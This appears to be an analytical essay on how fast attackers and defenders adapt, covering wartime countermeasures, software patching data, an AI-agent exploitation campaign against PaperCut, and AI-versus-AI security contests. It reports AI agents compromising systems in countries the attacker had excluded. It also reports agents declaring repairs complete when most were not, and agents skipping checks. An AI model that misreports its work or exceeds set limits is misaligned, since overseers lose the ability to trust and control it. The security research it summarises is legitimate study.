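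Cost determines how long either side can continue. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones*, points out that Russia's jet drones threaten the cheaper layer that makes Ukraine's whole defence affordable, though they don't defeat its missile defences. Ukraine can have an effective countermeasure and still run out of it. A Snake Island Institute report on Ukrainian air defence similarly treats the problem as managing scarcity, where a system has to be sustainable as well as effective. Western equipment arrived in small batches, with political conditions attached, while Russia kept changing its methods of attack.

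Scale has helped Ukraine too. CFR's *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum* credits Ukraine's expanded drone operations with much of the advance in February 2026, when Ukrainian forces retook 78 square miles in five days. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, cited by Forsal.pl, said Russia planned to build more than 7.3 million small attack drones in 2026. At this scale, a better design has to be mass-produced before it can affect the front.

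The German beam bombers faced the same limit in 1940. Kampfgruppe 100, the unit that used X-Gerät, never had more than 20 aircraft available and often flew with half that number. When the RAF marked targets later in the war, it might use 70. The German unit also steadily lost experienced crews through 1941, many of them in all, and could not replace them as quickly as it could replace a radio set. Price's account suggests that more aircraft and crews would have improved the bombing more than a more advanced beam.

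An AI system that could design a new interceptor overnight would still need motors, explosives, trained crews and a way to get the interceptor to the front. Even changing the settings on existing equipment can require information about the enemy's equipment that faster design does not provide. After the bombing of Coventry, British jammers needed only a different tone, but the British did not learn this until intelligence officers examined a captured German receiver.

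The cycle has continued in Ukraine, even though exchanges there are faster. CSIS's *Seven Contemporary Insights on the State of the Ukraine War* describes a spiral of adaptation on the battlefield, in long-range strikes and in industry. Some of the countermeasures are old. The Kyiv Independent reports that chaff, the modern form of Window, has recently returned in an updated version, more than 80 years after Hamburg.

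## How quickly software flaws are exploited and patched

Response times are easier to measure in computer security than in war, because software makers date their patches and investigators can often date the first attack. Attackers now tend to exploit flaws sooner than they did a few years ago, and organisations take longer to finish installing patches.

### From mistake to installed patch

A flaw begins as a programmer's mistake and may sit unnoticed for years. A researcher who finds it usually tells the maker, which checks the report, writes a patch and publishes it with a notice about the flaw. Customers then install the patch. If an attacker finds the flaw first, the maker may hear of it only after somebody notices the attacks.

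Finding a flaw and writing a patch are mainly technical work, and software can speed up both. Installing the patch depends mostly on an institution's procedures. A hypothetical hospital might need an hour to copy a patch to its 200 servers. But its staff must first find out which servers run the faulty program (3 days), test whether patient records still open after the change (5 days), get approval (4 days) and wait for a night when the servers can go offline (9 days). The hospital remains exposed during those 21 days, so copying the patch instantly would shorten its total exposure by only an hour.

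In the model by Cosandal and colleagues, a single defender finds and repairs every flaw, and repair has to outpace the growth in attackers. In practice, the software's maker repairs a flaw once, and then thousands of customers each have to install the patch, so every customer has its own queue of patches to install.

Software makers can also have a queue, because people have to check incoming reports of flaws before anyone writes a patch. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* argues that reports now arrive faster than people can check them, and that the backlog has forced some reporting programmes to close, including the one for cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data.

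Publishing a patch also helps attackers, who can compare the software before and after the change for clues to the flaw. The maker cannot distribute the fix without revealing this information. Because customers install patches at different times, attackers can try to exploit the flaw on machines that have not yet been updated. An AI system that updated all its copies at once would leave its opponents little to gain from studying the change.

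### Attacks that come before the patch

Time-to-exploit is the number of days from the release of a patch to the first known attack on the flaw. Google's threat researchers, including those at the security company Mandiant, have tracked the mean since 2018. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026) reports a mean of 63 days in 2018, −1 in 2024 and an estimated −7 in 2025. SoS-VO's *Time-To-Exploit* gives the 63 days for 2018 and 2019 combined, along with the next value in the series, and Information Security Buzz gives the two after that.

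| Period | Mean time-to-exploit, in days |
|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 63 |
| 2020 to early 2021 | 44 |
| 2021–22 | 32 |
| 2023 | 5 |
| 2024 | −1 |
| 2025 | −7 (estimate) |

A negative value means that the attack came before the patch. Google Threat Intelligence Group calls a flaw a zero-day if attackers exploited it before a patch was publicly available. The mean covers only flaws with a known attack (246 for 2021–22), so it doesn't describe the typical flaw, which attackers may never exploit.

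The mean combines two groups. If a share p of the flaws come under attack before the patch, by L days on average, and the rest come under attack G days after it, then:

mean time-to-exploit = (1 − p)·G − p·L

Suppose attackers exploit some flaws an average of 20 days before the patch and the rest an average of 30 days after it. If 30% of the flaws are exploited before the patch, the mean time from patch to exploitation is 15 days. If 70% are, the mean is −5 days, although neither kind of attack has become faster. Such a shift caused part of the real decline from 32 days to 5, since the share of zero-days rose from 62% in 2021–22 to 70% in 2023. But an eight-point shift could explain the whole decline only if the average times before and after the patch added up to about 340 days. Attacks after the patch probably came sooner as well. According to CPO Magazine, only two of the flaws first exploited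 after a patch in 2023 had gone unexploited for more than six months.

The most recent values need more care. L runs from the first attack until the maker releases a patch, so it grows if attackers start earlier, but also if the attack goes unnoticed for longer or the maker takes longer to respond. A mean of −7 days therefore partly reflects slow defence. The mean may also rise later, because attackers may first use a flaw from 2025 in 2027. In a group of 100 flaws, a single delay of two years would raise the mean from −7 to about zero.

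Installing patches faster cannot stop attacks that happen before a patch exists. Until the software's maker releases one, customers can only take the software offline, restrict access to it or watch for intruders. The three flaws that Mandiant saw attackers exploit most often in 2025, in business software from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft, were all zero-days, meaning they were first exploited before a patch was available.

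Installing the patches promptly still kept out later attackers, though a patch does not remove an intruder who is already inside. Help Net Security reports that at least two groups exploited the flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint server before the patches arrived in late July, and three more did so afterwards. Several suspected Chinese espionage groups began exploiting the SAP flaw only after SAP released its patch. These counts don't measure damage, but they show that an exploit can keep spreading among attackers after the patch is public.

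### How long installation takes

The broadest recent figures come from Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, which covers October 2024 to November 2025 and draws on almost a hundred contributors. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. The report found that organisations fully repaired 26% of these flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before. According to CyberScoop, the 26% figure is based on more than 13,000 organisations. The median time to a full repair rose from 32 days to 43.

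The median of 43 days probably understates how long organisations take to repair flaws, because it presumably covers only the repairs they finished. They fully repaired only about a quarter of the flaws, so a median over all the flaws would be longer.

Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, reports a much shorter median of 9 days from detection to repair, unchanged from earlier years. Abbasi works for Qualys, a security company that gave Verizon more than a billion repair records, each covering one flaw on one machine. Verizon's 43 days measure the time until an organisation has dealt with a flaw on every machine. If the imaginary hospital repaired its median server on day 9 and its last on day 43, both figures would be right, but an attacker could still get in through any one of the servers not yet repaired.

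The main change in 2025 was that organisations had more flaws to repair. The median organisation in Verizon's data had 50% more catalogued flaws to repair than a year earlier (16 compared with 11, according to CISO Platform). In the Qualys records, the number of cases (a catalogued flaw on a particular machine) rose 78% to 527 million, though some of that growth may come from Qualys scanning more machines. Twenty-eight days after CISA had listed a flaw, 35% of cases were still open, up from 27% in 2024. Yet those percentages imply that organisations had closed about 343 million cases by that point, almost 60% more than the roughly 216 million they had closed the year before.

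Verizon's researchers suggested that the curve might show a "speed of light" for patching, a limit on any process that depends on human triage, scheduled downtime and approvals. Abbasi agrees and concludes that only automated repair, which Qualys sells, can close the gap. The evidence for a fixed limit is thin. Organisations got faster in each of the previous two years while their workload was growing, and one bad year might reflect an unusually heavy load. Some organisations avoid part of the delay by repairing likely targets before CISA lists them. They closed 63.7 million cases this way in 2025, 30% more than in 2024, but these cases fell from 16.6% to 12.1% of the total.

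Some security problems last for months even though fixing them doesn't require a patch from the software maker. Among the suppliers whose cloud accounts Verizon's study covered, it took almost eight months to resolve half of the problems with weak passwords and badly set permissions.

### Fast criminals and patient spies

Criminal groups often divide the work, with one breaking into many organisations and handing the access to another, which uses it for extortion. *M-Trends 2026*, Mandiant's annual review of the break-ins it investigates, reports that the median time from break-in to hand-off fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025 (Kutscher, 2026).

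The criminal market for access to hacked systems, a human institution, cut the delay in handing over that access from hours to seconds, mostly by reorganising the work. According to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026), the group that broke in used to sell its access on underground markets. Now it increasingly works with a partner from the start and installs the partner's software during the break-in, without waiting for a sale. SecurityWeek's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) adds that the hand-off is often automatic.

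The 22-second figure measures the time until the partner has access, not until it uses that access. Help Net Security describes a 2025 case in which the partner first became active about 70 minutes after the infection. Hand-offs of any kind appeared in only 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, up from 4% in 2022.

The median time defenders take to notice intruders fell from 146 days in 2015 to 10 in 2023, then rose to 11 in 2024 and 14 in 2025. Mandiant attributes the latest rise largely to more cases of long-term espionage and of North Korean IT workers who took jobs under false identities. The median in both categories was 122 days, so more of these cases can raise the overall figure even if no organisation becomes less alert.

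Short detection times can overstate how well defenders are doing, partly because some criminals want their victims to know about the intrusion. In ransomware cases, where criminals lock a victim's data and demand payment, the attackers themselves told the victim 44% of the time. Mandiant can also count only the intrusions that somebody eventually found, so spies may go undetected for longer than its figures show.

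Spies gain by staying hidden. Intrusions using BRICKSTORM, a program that gives its operators a hidden way back into a network, lasted 393 days on average before detection. Its users install it on devices that ordinary security software cannot monitor. Many organisations delete their activity logs after 90 days, so when they find such an intruder they can no longer tell how it got in. Google Threat Intelligence Group thinks the operators of one BRICKSTORM campaign may also have stolen source code from the companies they entered, which could help them find several new flaws and exploit them before patches are ready.

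A defender who reacts within minutes would do much better against the criminals than against the spies. Once an alert arrives, fast software can close off the access before a second group uses it. If an intruder triggers no alert, reacting faster doesn't help until detection improves.

Some attackers have switched from email to phone calls. Email phishing, in which a fraudulent message tricks someone into giving access, fell from 22% of Mandiant's cases in 2022 to 6% in 2025, when phone calls accounted for 11%. Kutscher attributes the shift to improvements in automated filters. Calls are much harder to filter, and they exploit people the automation did not cover, such as help desk staff who can be talked into resetting a password.

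AI had little to do with these trends up to 2025. Kutscher writes that most successful intrusions that year still came from human and systemic failures. Verizon likewise found that attackers used AI mainly for familiar methods. Less than 2.5% of the AI-assisted malware it observed involved rare techniques.

### The PaperCut campaign

The campaign against the print-management program PaperCut in the summer of 2026 shows more clearly what AI can add. On 27 August, PaperCut's maker issued emergency patches for two flaws that, according to SC Media (2026), attackers were already exploiting. Four days later another attacker, who probably speaks Russian, set AI agents to work on the same flaws.

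GreyNoise (2026), a security company that studies attackers through a network of sensors, published a dated account.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 August | PaperCut publishes its notice |
| 31 August, 14:45 | The attacker starts from an empty workspace |
| 31 August, 18:40 | First successful break-in at a real organisation |
| 1 September, 08:30 | Mass campaign begins: 11 organisations in 26 seconds, 78 in the first hour |
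| 1 September, 23:12 | More than 223 systems compromised |
| 2 September, 15:46 | Last break-in of the campaign that GreyNoise observed |

The attacker compared the versions of PaperCut from before and after the patch, and had a working attack just under four hours later. Hundreds of AI agents then compromised at least 440 systems, belonging to 395 organisations that GreyNoise could identify and some that it could not. Schools and universities were the largest group of victims, probably because many of them use PaperCut.

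People caused most of the remaining delays. The attacker let four days pass after the patch, and almost 14 hours went by between the first break-in and the mass campaign. At one point the software requested permission to continue, and the next recorded step followed within five minutes. An organisation that has to schedule a meeting before changing a server moves much more slowly.

After breaking in, the attacker went on to gain control of the victim's wider network at only 12 organisations that GreyNoise saw, about 3% of those identified. The fastest case took five minutes, but the attacker left many other victims alone for days or did not return to them at all. In at least one case an ordinary web firewall stopped the attack.

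The attack was fast, but the attacker lost some control over the agents. The attacker had listed 28 countries to avoid, yet by GreyNoise's count, 20 of the 440 systems were in those countries, including nine in South Africa. GreyNoise doesn't know why the agents ignored the list. A government using such agents against one country could hit an ally through the same kind of error.

Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* (2026) examined files from the same campaign and concluded that AI's greatest effect was to reduce the human effort needed, not to produce a new technique. This is consistent with GreyNoise's timings, but nobody has compared the campaign with a skilled team working on the same flaws without AI. Such a team might also have had a working attack within a day, but it would have had more trouble running hundreds of break-ins at once. The campaign's AI agents also faced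 mostly ordinary defences, whereas in the laboratory contests both sides use AI.

### Shorter deadlines for fewer flaws

The US government had already tightened its patching rules that summer. On 10 June 2026 CISA (2026) issued a directive that sets patching deadlines for federal civilian agencies by risk. It replaced an approach that, as the security company Tenable (2026) explains, gave every flaw in the catalogue the same deadline. One reason CISA gave for the change was that AI may further shorten the time between a patch and the first attack.

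CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) has agencies ask four questions about each flaw: whether outsiders can reach the machine from the internet, whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether an attacker can automate every step, and whether success would give partial or total control. Agencies have three days to fix flaws with the most dangerous combination of answers. Paubox (2026) reports that they have two weeks or two months to fix others, and may leave the least serious until the next scheduled upgrade. At one large agency, only 1% of flaws fell into the three-day group and 60% could wait for the next upgrade.

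This is a sensible response to a queue that is growing faster than agencies can clear it, because they now fix the most dangerous flaws first, even if their total capacity stays the same. The weakness is that attackers can also read the rules and may turn to flaws that agencies have put off. CISA would then have to notice the attacks and add those flaws to the catalogue before the deadlines changed.

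For some flaws, agencies must also check whether anyone broke in before they installed the patch. This check can reveal zero-day break-ins after they happen. Without it, an agency that met its deadline could assume it was safe while an intruder remained inside.

Changing the rules across a large system also takes time. The shortest deadline in the directive is three days, but FedRAMP, the programme that authorises cloud services for federal use, set 7 December 2026 as the date by which its matching rules become mandatory (FedRAMP, 2026), almost six months after the directive.

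The PaperCut campaign gives a rough test of that deadline. An organisation that installed the patch within three days of its release would have finished on 30 August, one day before the attacker began. One that took two weeks, or Verizon's median of 43 days, would have been vulnerable throughout the campaign. But three days was enough only because the attacker did not start as soon as the patch was out. If the attacker had started when PaperCut released it, the first break-in could have come within hours, and the mass campaign would have been over before the deadline.

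## Experiments in which AI attackers and AI defenders both adapt

Researchers have staged contests in which, unlike in the PaperCut campaign, machines play both sides and each can respond within minutes.

### The Cyber Grand Challenge

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, held the first hacking tournament between machines in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. It hoped automated defence might one day overturn the "attacker-dominated status quo" described in its *Cyber Grand Challenge*. More than 100 teams entered and seven systems reached the final. According to DARPA's archive, the final ran for 96 rounds in just over nine hours, or about one every six minutes.

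According to Brumley (2018), whose team built the winning system, DARPA sent every system the same programs. Without outside help, each system had to find flaws in them, write exploits and patch its own copies. The organisers then ran each exploit against the other teams' copies, including the patched ones, and checked whether the patched programs were secure and still worked.

*Team With Carnegie Mellon Roots Wins Machine Hacking Contest* (Zurier, 2016) reports that Mayhem won after leading for most of the day, even though it crashed more than halfway through. DARPA (2016) announced that Mayhem would be the first machine to play in the human tournament at DEF CON, a hacker convention in the same city. Mayhem finished last of the 15 teams there, with 72,047 points to the 14th team's 73,368 and the winner's 113,555 (LegitBS, *2016 DEF CON CTF Final Scores*, 2016), though it was ahead of some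 human teams at many points in the game.

Members of the Mayhem team say in ForAllSecure's *The Hacker Mind Podcast* that they had technical problems and that machines were not very flexible. The contests also differed, with about 100 programs of mostly easy or medium difficulty in the machines' tournament and perhaps a dozen harder ones in the human one. Automation did better with many modest problems than with a few hard ones. The contests took place a decade ago, before large language models, so the ranking is no guide to current systems.

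### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's second contest ran from 2023 to 2025 and used real open-source software. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) studied the contest's records and the code of all seven finalists. Several of the researchers work at Georgia Tech, which was part of the winning team. The final lasted about 143 hours with no human help. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models.

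DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). In the semifinal a year earlier, the figures were 37% and 25%. The systems took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. That average covers only the patches that a system managed to produce and excludes the time needed to review and install them, so it is not directly comparable with the median of 43 days that organisations in Verizon's data needed to finish repairing a flaw.

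DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. Its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts any success as a task, including proving that a flaw exists or correctly judging a bug report. The teams spent $359,000 in all, or about $6,600 for each of the 43 planted and 11 real flaws that at least one team patched, although several teams often paid to fix the same flaw.

DARPA first counted 18 real flaws, meaning ones that nobody had planted. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, of which the systems had patched 12. DARPA then paid the finalists to use their systems on important software, and by March 2026 they had found 83 more, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

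A patch can pass every automatic test and still be wrong. Zhang and colleagues gave two general-purpose patching agents the planted flaws, with proof that each could be triggered. Experts then reviewed the patches that had passed the tests and rejected 20 of 53 from one agent and 26 of 57 from the other. Some patches stopped the crash without removing its cause, and others changed the program's behaviour in ways the tests didn't cover. One left an image with the wrong colours along its edges. The two highest-scoring finalists did better, with about 16% and 21% of their patches wrong.

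Reliability mattered as much as skill. A system that can respond in minutes loses that advantage while it is down. The winner scored 393 points to the runner-up's 219, and Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gaps between teams to systems that stopped working. One unusually large program needed about a terabyte of disk space and probably disabled two of the leading systems. They estimate that a system using fairly ordinary methods would have finished in the top three if it had kept running.

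The contest rewarded speed, since a patch submitted at once earned twice as much as one submitted at the last minute. But it didn't test whether patches could survive an opponent who adapts. The organisers checked each patch against the exploits that all seven teams had found for the original program. A team earned nothing for studying a rival's patch and finding a way around it.

### An attacker that reads each repair

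Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* They built five software environments around flaws with no published description or fix, so that the AI agents couldn't look up the answer. Four came from flaws the researchers had investigated themselves, and the fifth was a variant they constructed. The collection included flaws that were still unpatched after the researchers had privately reported them.

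In the first tests, seven AI systems, each a model plus the software that lets it use tools, tried to exploit each flaw in some runs and repair it in others. Fixed programs, not other AI models, graded the work from 0 to 1, with partial credit. A repair had to preserve the flawed software's functions.

In a second experiment, agents took turns on the same software over many rounds. The defender changed the code, and the attacker then read the change and tried to break in. The attacker also had the original exploit when it was available, and the defender could see the attacker's exploits. To win a round, the defender needed a repair that built correctly, kept the software working and withstood attack. These contests used the model GPT-5.6 Sol.

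| Environment | Attack score, tested alone | Repair score, tested alone | Rounds the defender won when taking turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.50 | 2 of 49 |
| B | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0 of 21 |
| C | 0.19 | 0 | 0 of 11 |
| D0 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 of 14 |
| D1 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0 of 22 |

When repair and attack were tested separately, repair did better in two environments and attack in three. When the agents took turns, the attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender had changed the code.

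An attacker was also counted as winning if the repair broke the software or never stopped the original exploit, so the 115 wins don't show that attackers got around that many working repairs. In environments C, D0 and D1, which account for 47 of the wins, repairs scored close to zero even when nobody attacked them afterwards, so there were probably few working repairs to get around. Heldt and colleagues examined only five rounds in detail. In one of them, they confirmed that the repair stopped the original exploit, the attacker read the repair, and a later attack succeeded.

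The rounds are also not independent, because each contest carried the same agents and the same altered software from one round to the next. A defender that misunderstood the flaw at the start could lose several rounds in a row because of that one mistake, so 117 rounds provide much less evidence than 117 separate contests would.

The researchers also examined 524 intervals between tests in which the defender's software had stopped the original exploit and its code had not changed. At least one other exploit succeeded in 92 of them, or 18%. This is far below the attackers' win rate, which suggests that many of the 115 defeats came from repairs that did not stop the original exploit. The 18% may underestimate how often a repair leaves another way in, because the intervals include unfinished work, a program that no longer runs also stops an exploit, and the test could only count exploits that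 somebody had tried.

The rules of the contest may have mattered most in Environment A. When agents took turns on its software, the attacker won 47 of 49 rounds. In a separate experiment on the same software with a newer model, GPT-6 Sol, the repair earned full marks and the attack earned none in all three matched attempts. The models were different, so the change of rules may not explain the whole reversal. But an attacker that took turns could read the repair and often start from a working exploit, while one tested alone had to find its own way into the original program.

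The researchers chose software they knew well enough to judge the repairs, and models that had done well on earlier security tests, so the results don't give a rate for software in general. Repair scored higher than attack in two further environments, both built around weaknesses in cryptography. Outsiders need permission to rerun the main tests because the code and exploits remain private until the flaws are fixed.

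Defenders also judged their own work poorly. When agents working on the nonpublic software reported a complete repair, the repair earned less than full marks in 9 of 12 cases. An agent that believes it has finished has no reason to keep working, so its real response time includes the time until somebody shows it that the repair has failed.

### Matches of fifteen minutes

Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, reported a result that looks much better for defenders. They ran 23 matches on Hack The Box, a training site for hackers. Each of the two teams received an identical vulnerable machine and had one AI agent to protect it and another to attack the opponent's. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4. The site deducted points from a team whose services went down.

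The defending agent patched at least one flaw in 54.3% of the 46 team performances, and the attacking agent gained entry in 28.3%. If the true rates were equal, a difference that large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. The researchers then applied stricter definitions of successful defence.

| What counts as success | Team performances | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker gains entry | 13 of 46 | 28.3% |
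| Defender patches at least one flaw | 25 of 46 | 54.3% |
| Defender also keeps every service running throughout | 11 of 46 | 23.9% |
| Defender also keeps the attacker out | 7 of 46 | 15.2% |

Under either stricter definition, the difference between attack and defence was no longer statistically significant. Balassone and colleagues interpret this as near-parity, but there were too few matches to support that conclusion. On the strictest definition, attackers led by 13 percentage points, with an uncertainty range from a defender lead of about 4 points to an attacker lead of about 30.

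The looser definition is also a poor measure of safety, because fixing one flaw is not the same as keeping an opponent out. In the published match records, opponents broke into 8 of the 25 machines whose defender had patched something and 5 of the 21 whose defender had patched nothing. Patching didn't visibly reduce break-ins, but some break-ins may have happened before the patch, and machines with easily found flaws would attract both more patches and more attacks.

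Twelve matches ended in draws, most often because neither side took anything from the other. Only 3 of the 11 decisive results came from a successful attack. In the other eight, the winner was the team that kept its own services running better, and defenders often damaged theirs by changing settings unrelated to the flaw. People sometimes had to redirect the agents, so the matches weren't fully automatic. The researchers acknowledge that 15 minutes was often too short for an attack with several stages. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) used the same software in 20-minute matches between different models, and attacks again had very little success.

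The study's first two authors work for Alias Robotics, which developed CAI, the software that ran the agents, and the paper closes by urging defenders to adopt it. A year later, Mayoral-Vilches (2026), in *Certifying Ghosts*, cited the matches as evidence that AI defenders "out-patch attackers", but did not repeat there that the defenders' lead had disappeared under stricter definitions. It also argues that European security rules now need continuous defence by AI agents, and demonstrates the idea with a defender from the CAI family. These interests are a good reason to consider all the original results rather than only the first comparison, but they don't discredit the numbers, since the study's abstract includes the less favourable ones.

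### The advantage of moving last

The contests differ in what each side knows and what it has to do.

| Contest | What the attacker works from | What the defender must do | Defender's successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Cyber Challenge | The original program | Stop the known exploits and keep the program working | 43 of 63 planted flaws, all teams together |
| Balassone and colleagues, loosest definition | The address of the opponent's machine | Patch one flaw | 25 of 46 |
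| Balassone and colleagues, strictest definition | The address of the opponent's machine | Patch one flaw, keep services running and keep the attacker out | 7 of 46 |
| Heldt and colleagues, taking turns | The repaired code, and the original exploit if available | Produce a working repair that withstands a new attack | 2 of 117 |

The side that moves last, after seeing the other's latest move, has an advantage that doesn't depend on skill or speed. In matching pennies, a player who sees the other's coin before choosing wins every time. If an attacker always needs an hour to get past the latest repair, and a defender always needs an hour to repair the latest breach, each is ahead half the time. But if the judges always look just after the same side's turn, they will record a win for that side in every round.

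A win rate close to 100% is possible even when the two sides are evenly matched. To find out how evenly matched they are, researchers would need to record how long each repair held and how long each breach stayed open. Heldt and colleagues report who won each round, which shows that a visible repair often fails but not how quickly. Balassone and colleagues recommend measuring times in future work.

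In the 15-minute matches, by contrast, the defending agent had more information than the attacker. It had the password to its own machine and could examine everything on it, while the attacker started with only an address. Real conflicts include both situations. Anyone can study the patch for a program that customers install themselves, as the PaperCut attacker did. A company that runs a program only on its own servers can change it without publishing anything, so attackers have to discover the change by trial and error.

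The definition of a win favours the attacker in most realistic cases, because the attacker needs only one way in and the defender has to close them all. If a repair has a 90% chance of withstanding each exploit, and the exploits succeed or fail independently, it has a 59% chance of withstanding five and a 35% chance of withstanding ten. An attacker that can generate attempts with little effort therefore gains from their number as well as their speed. The defender's best response is to remove the cause that the exploits share. Some systems in the AI Cyber Challenge did this when they recognised the same mistake in several places in one program and fixed them together, including places where they hadn't found an exploit.

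### Whether equal speed produces balance

Balassone and colleagues ran matches in which both sides used the same model and had the same 15 minutes, yet defenders succeeded 54% or 15% of the time, depending on how success was defined. Heldt and colleagues also had one model play both roles, and the defender almost never won. Equal speed is therefore not enough to produce balance, because one side can still have an advantage from the order of moves, what each side can see, and how much each has to get right.

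The models of software flaws discussed earlier imply that improving attackers and defenders equally need not preserve a balance either. Giving both sides a better AI model also doesn't improve them equally. Heldt and colleagues had three systems each attack and repair the same 209 publicly known flaws. Two of the systems differed only in the OpenAI model they used.

| Model | Successful attacks | Successful repairs |
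|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 161 of 209 | 175 of 209 |
| GPT-5.5 | 201 of 209 | 178 of 209 |

With the later model, attackers succeeded 40 more times and defenders only 3 more. Repair's small lead, which could have been chance, became a lead of 11 percentage points for attack. The comparison covers only one pair of models and one broad class of flaw, and the pattern may not last. GPT-5.5 succeeded at 96% of the attacks, which leaves almost no room for improvement, while repair could still catch up. A repair had to stop only the known exploit, so the count doesn't include later attempts to get around the repair.

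The same reasoning applies when an AI system is fixing its own weaknesses while people look for new ones. Its operators can hide the repairs, so people would not see them as the attackers did in Heldt and colleagues' contests. The system can also wait for people to commit to a method before it responds. But if it quickly patches the example it has seen and misses the cause, people just move on to the next variant. These experiments don't show how much a faster response would help the system, because nobody has yet run the same contest twice with one side deliberately slowed down.

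## What limits how fast an AI system can adapt

Without an experiment that slows one side down, we have to estimate the value of speed from what an AI system must do before it can respond differently. A system that thinks a thousand times as fast as a person rarely responds a thousand times as fast, because observing, testing and installing a change may take no less time. The delay also depends on which part of the system has to change.

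### Four ways to change

AI agents built on language models can change their behaviour in four main ways. The times below are rough estimates because studies of learning agents seldom report them.

| Method | Usual time | What it can change | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning within a session | Seconds to minutes | The next action, in light of what has just happened | Other copies learn nothing, and the lesson disappears with the session |
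| Notes and tools shared among copies | Minutes to hours | What every copy can look up or use | Each copy must find the right note and apply it properly |
| Further training | Hours to weeks | Skills and habits | Can damage other skills, and needs new checks |
| A new model | Months | Almost anything | Too slow for a short conflict |

Within a session, a model acts on its context, the text available to it, which includes the results of its earlier actions. The context has limited room, so keeping old experience leaves less space for new experience. Further training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to any context. These changes take up no room in the context and last beyond the session.

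In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) compared reinforcement learning, a form of training that makes successful actions more likely, with the quicker method of keeping records of earlier attempts in the model's context. They gave a small model 109 tasks in four environments, such as a code repository and a database, and scored each task before the model could learn from it. The average success rate was 28.8% without learning, 37.0% with reinforcement learning, 49.4% with records in the context, and 51.6% with both. The quicker method therefore worked better overall, though training did about as well on the database tasks, which formed the longest series.

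The records let the model navigate a familiar environment in fewer steps, but they also led it to skip checks. On the database tasks, it increasingly submitted answers without running a single test query. Adding reinforcement learning restored much of the checking.

One copy of an AI system can pass a lesson to other copies through written notes. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) had an agent attempt 97 customer-service tasks at a simulated bank four times each and write a short rule into a shared store after each attempt. The agent's success rate was 1.6 times its rate without notes when it learned only whether it had succeeded, and 2.6 times that rate when it also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure. The researchers work for the company that makes the note system. Because the agent repeated the same tasks, the experiment mainly shows that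 notes can preserve a known answer, not that they help with a new problem.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) is a harder test, with 120 workplace tasks. Each task has five levels, and later levels build on earlier ones. The agents could keep notes and skills, but their weights stayed fixed. The best agent passed 47.7% of the levels and completed all five in 23.3% of the tasks. Giving agents feedback and a second attempt after a failure raised the share of levels passed by a median of only 5.3 percentage points.

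Some agents can also edit their own instructions, tools and code. *Continual Learning Exam* distinguishes knowing more about a task from getting better at learning, and uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only for the second. According to the paper, products such as Claude Cowork and Codex mostly follow memory procedures their designers set in advance, though the agents have some choice about what to keep. An agent that writes itself a useful note has adapted, but it may not adapt any faster next time.

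*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) argues that agents can keep learning through memory without constant changes to their weights. Tablan and colleagues explain that every change to the weights requires computing equipment and new safety tests, and may make the model lose an ability, so operators have practical reasons to prefer learning through memory.

Replacing the model changes an AI system the most and usually takes the longest. Anthropic released its model Opus 4.7 in April 2026, and by October *Continual Learning Exam* was reporting results for Opus 5. Notes can remain useful after the model is replaced. In a second experiment by Tablan and colleagues, two models from different companies each did better with the other's notes than with none.

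### The arithmetic of delay

Suppose that a response takes an amount of thinking T, plus an amount F of everything that doesn't speed up, such as waiting for results. If thinking becomes k times as fast, then:

response time = T/k + F

Computer scientists call this rule Amdahl's law. The two cases below illustrate it with invented numbers and assume that thinking becomes a thousand times as fast.

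| | Answering a new battlefield tactic | Repairing a software flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | 10 days | 30 hours |
| Everything else | 20 days of observation and action | 1 hour of testing |
| Response time before | 30 days | 31 hours |
| Response time after | 20.01 days | 1.03 hours |
| Improvement | 1.5 times | 30 times |

In the battlefield case, thinking ten times faster would have cut the response time to 21 days. A further hundredfold increase in thinking speed would save less than one more day, and even instant thought would make the response at most 1.5 times as fast as it was with no speed-up.

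If a human opponent still takes the original time to adapt, the earlier matching-pennies formula implies that the AI system is ahead about 60% of the time in the battlefield case and 97% in the software case.

A thousandfold speed-up is also generous. *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes a possible powerful AI that works at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. At those speeds, the software repair would be about 8 to 24 times faster.

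### Waiting for evidence

A system has to detect a change before it can respond, and a single loss may just be bad luck. Suppose a system normally wins 60% of its encounters, and a new human tactic cuts this to 50%. A standard statistical calculation shows that the system needs about 150 encounters for an 80% chance of detecting the drop, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. An online fraud filter that handles a thousand cases a day could collect that many in under four hours. However fast it computes, a system that faces one attack a day would need about five months.

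If a defender has a record of exactly how an attacker got in, it may be able to design a repair after one loss. Similarly, the agents in the bank experiment learned more from a full correction than from being told only whether they had succeeded. Opponents therefore have a reason to hide how they won as well as the fact that they won. They can also limit the evidence a defender gets by attacking rarely.

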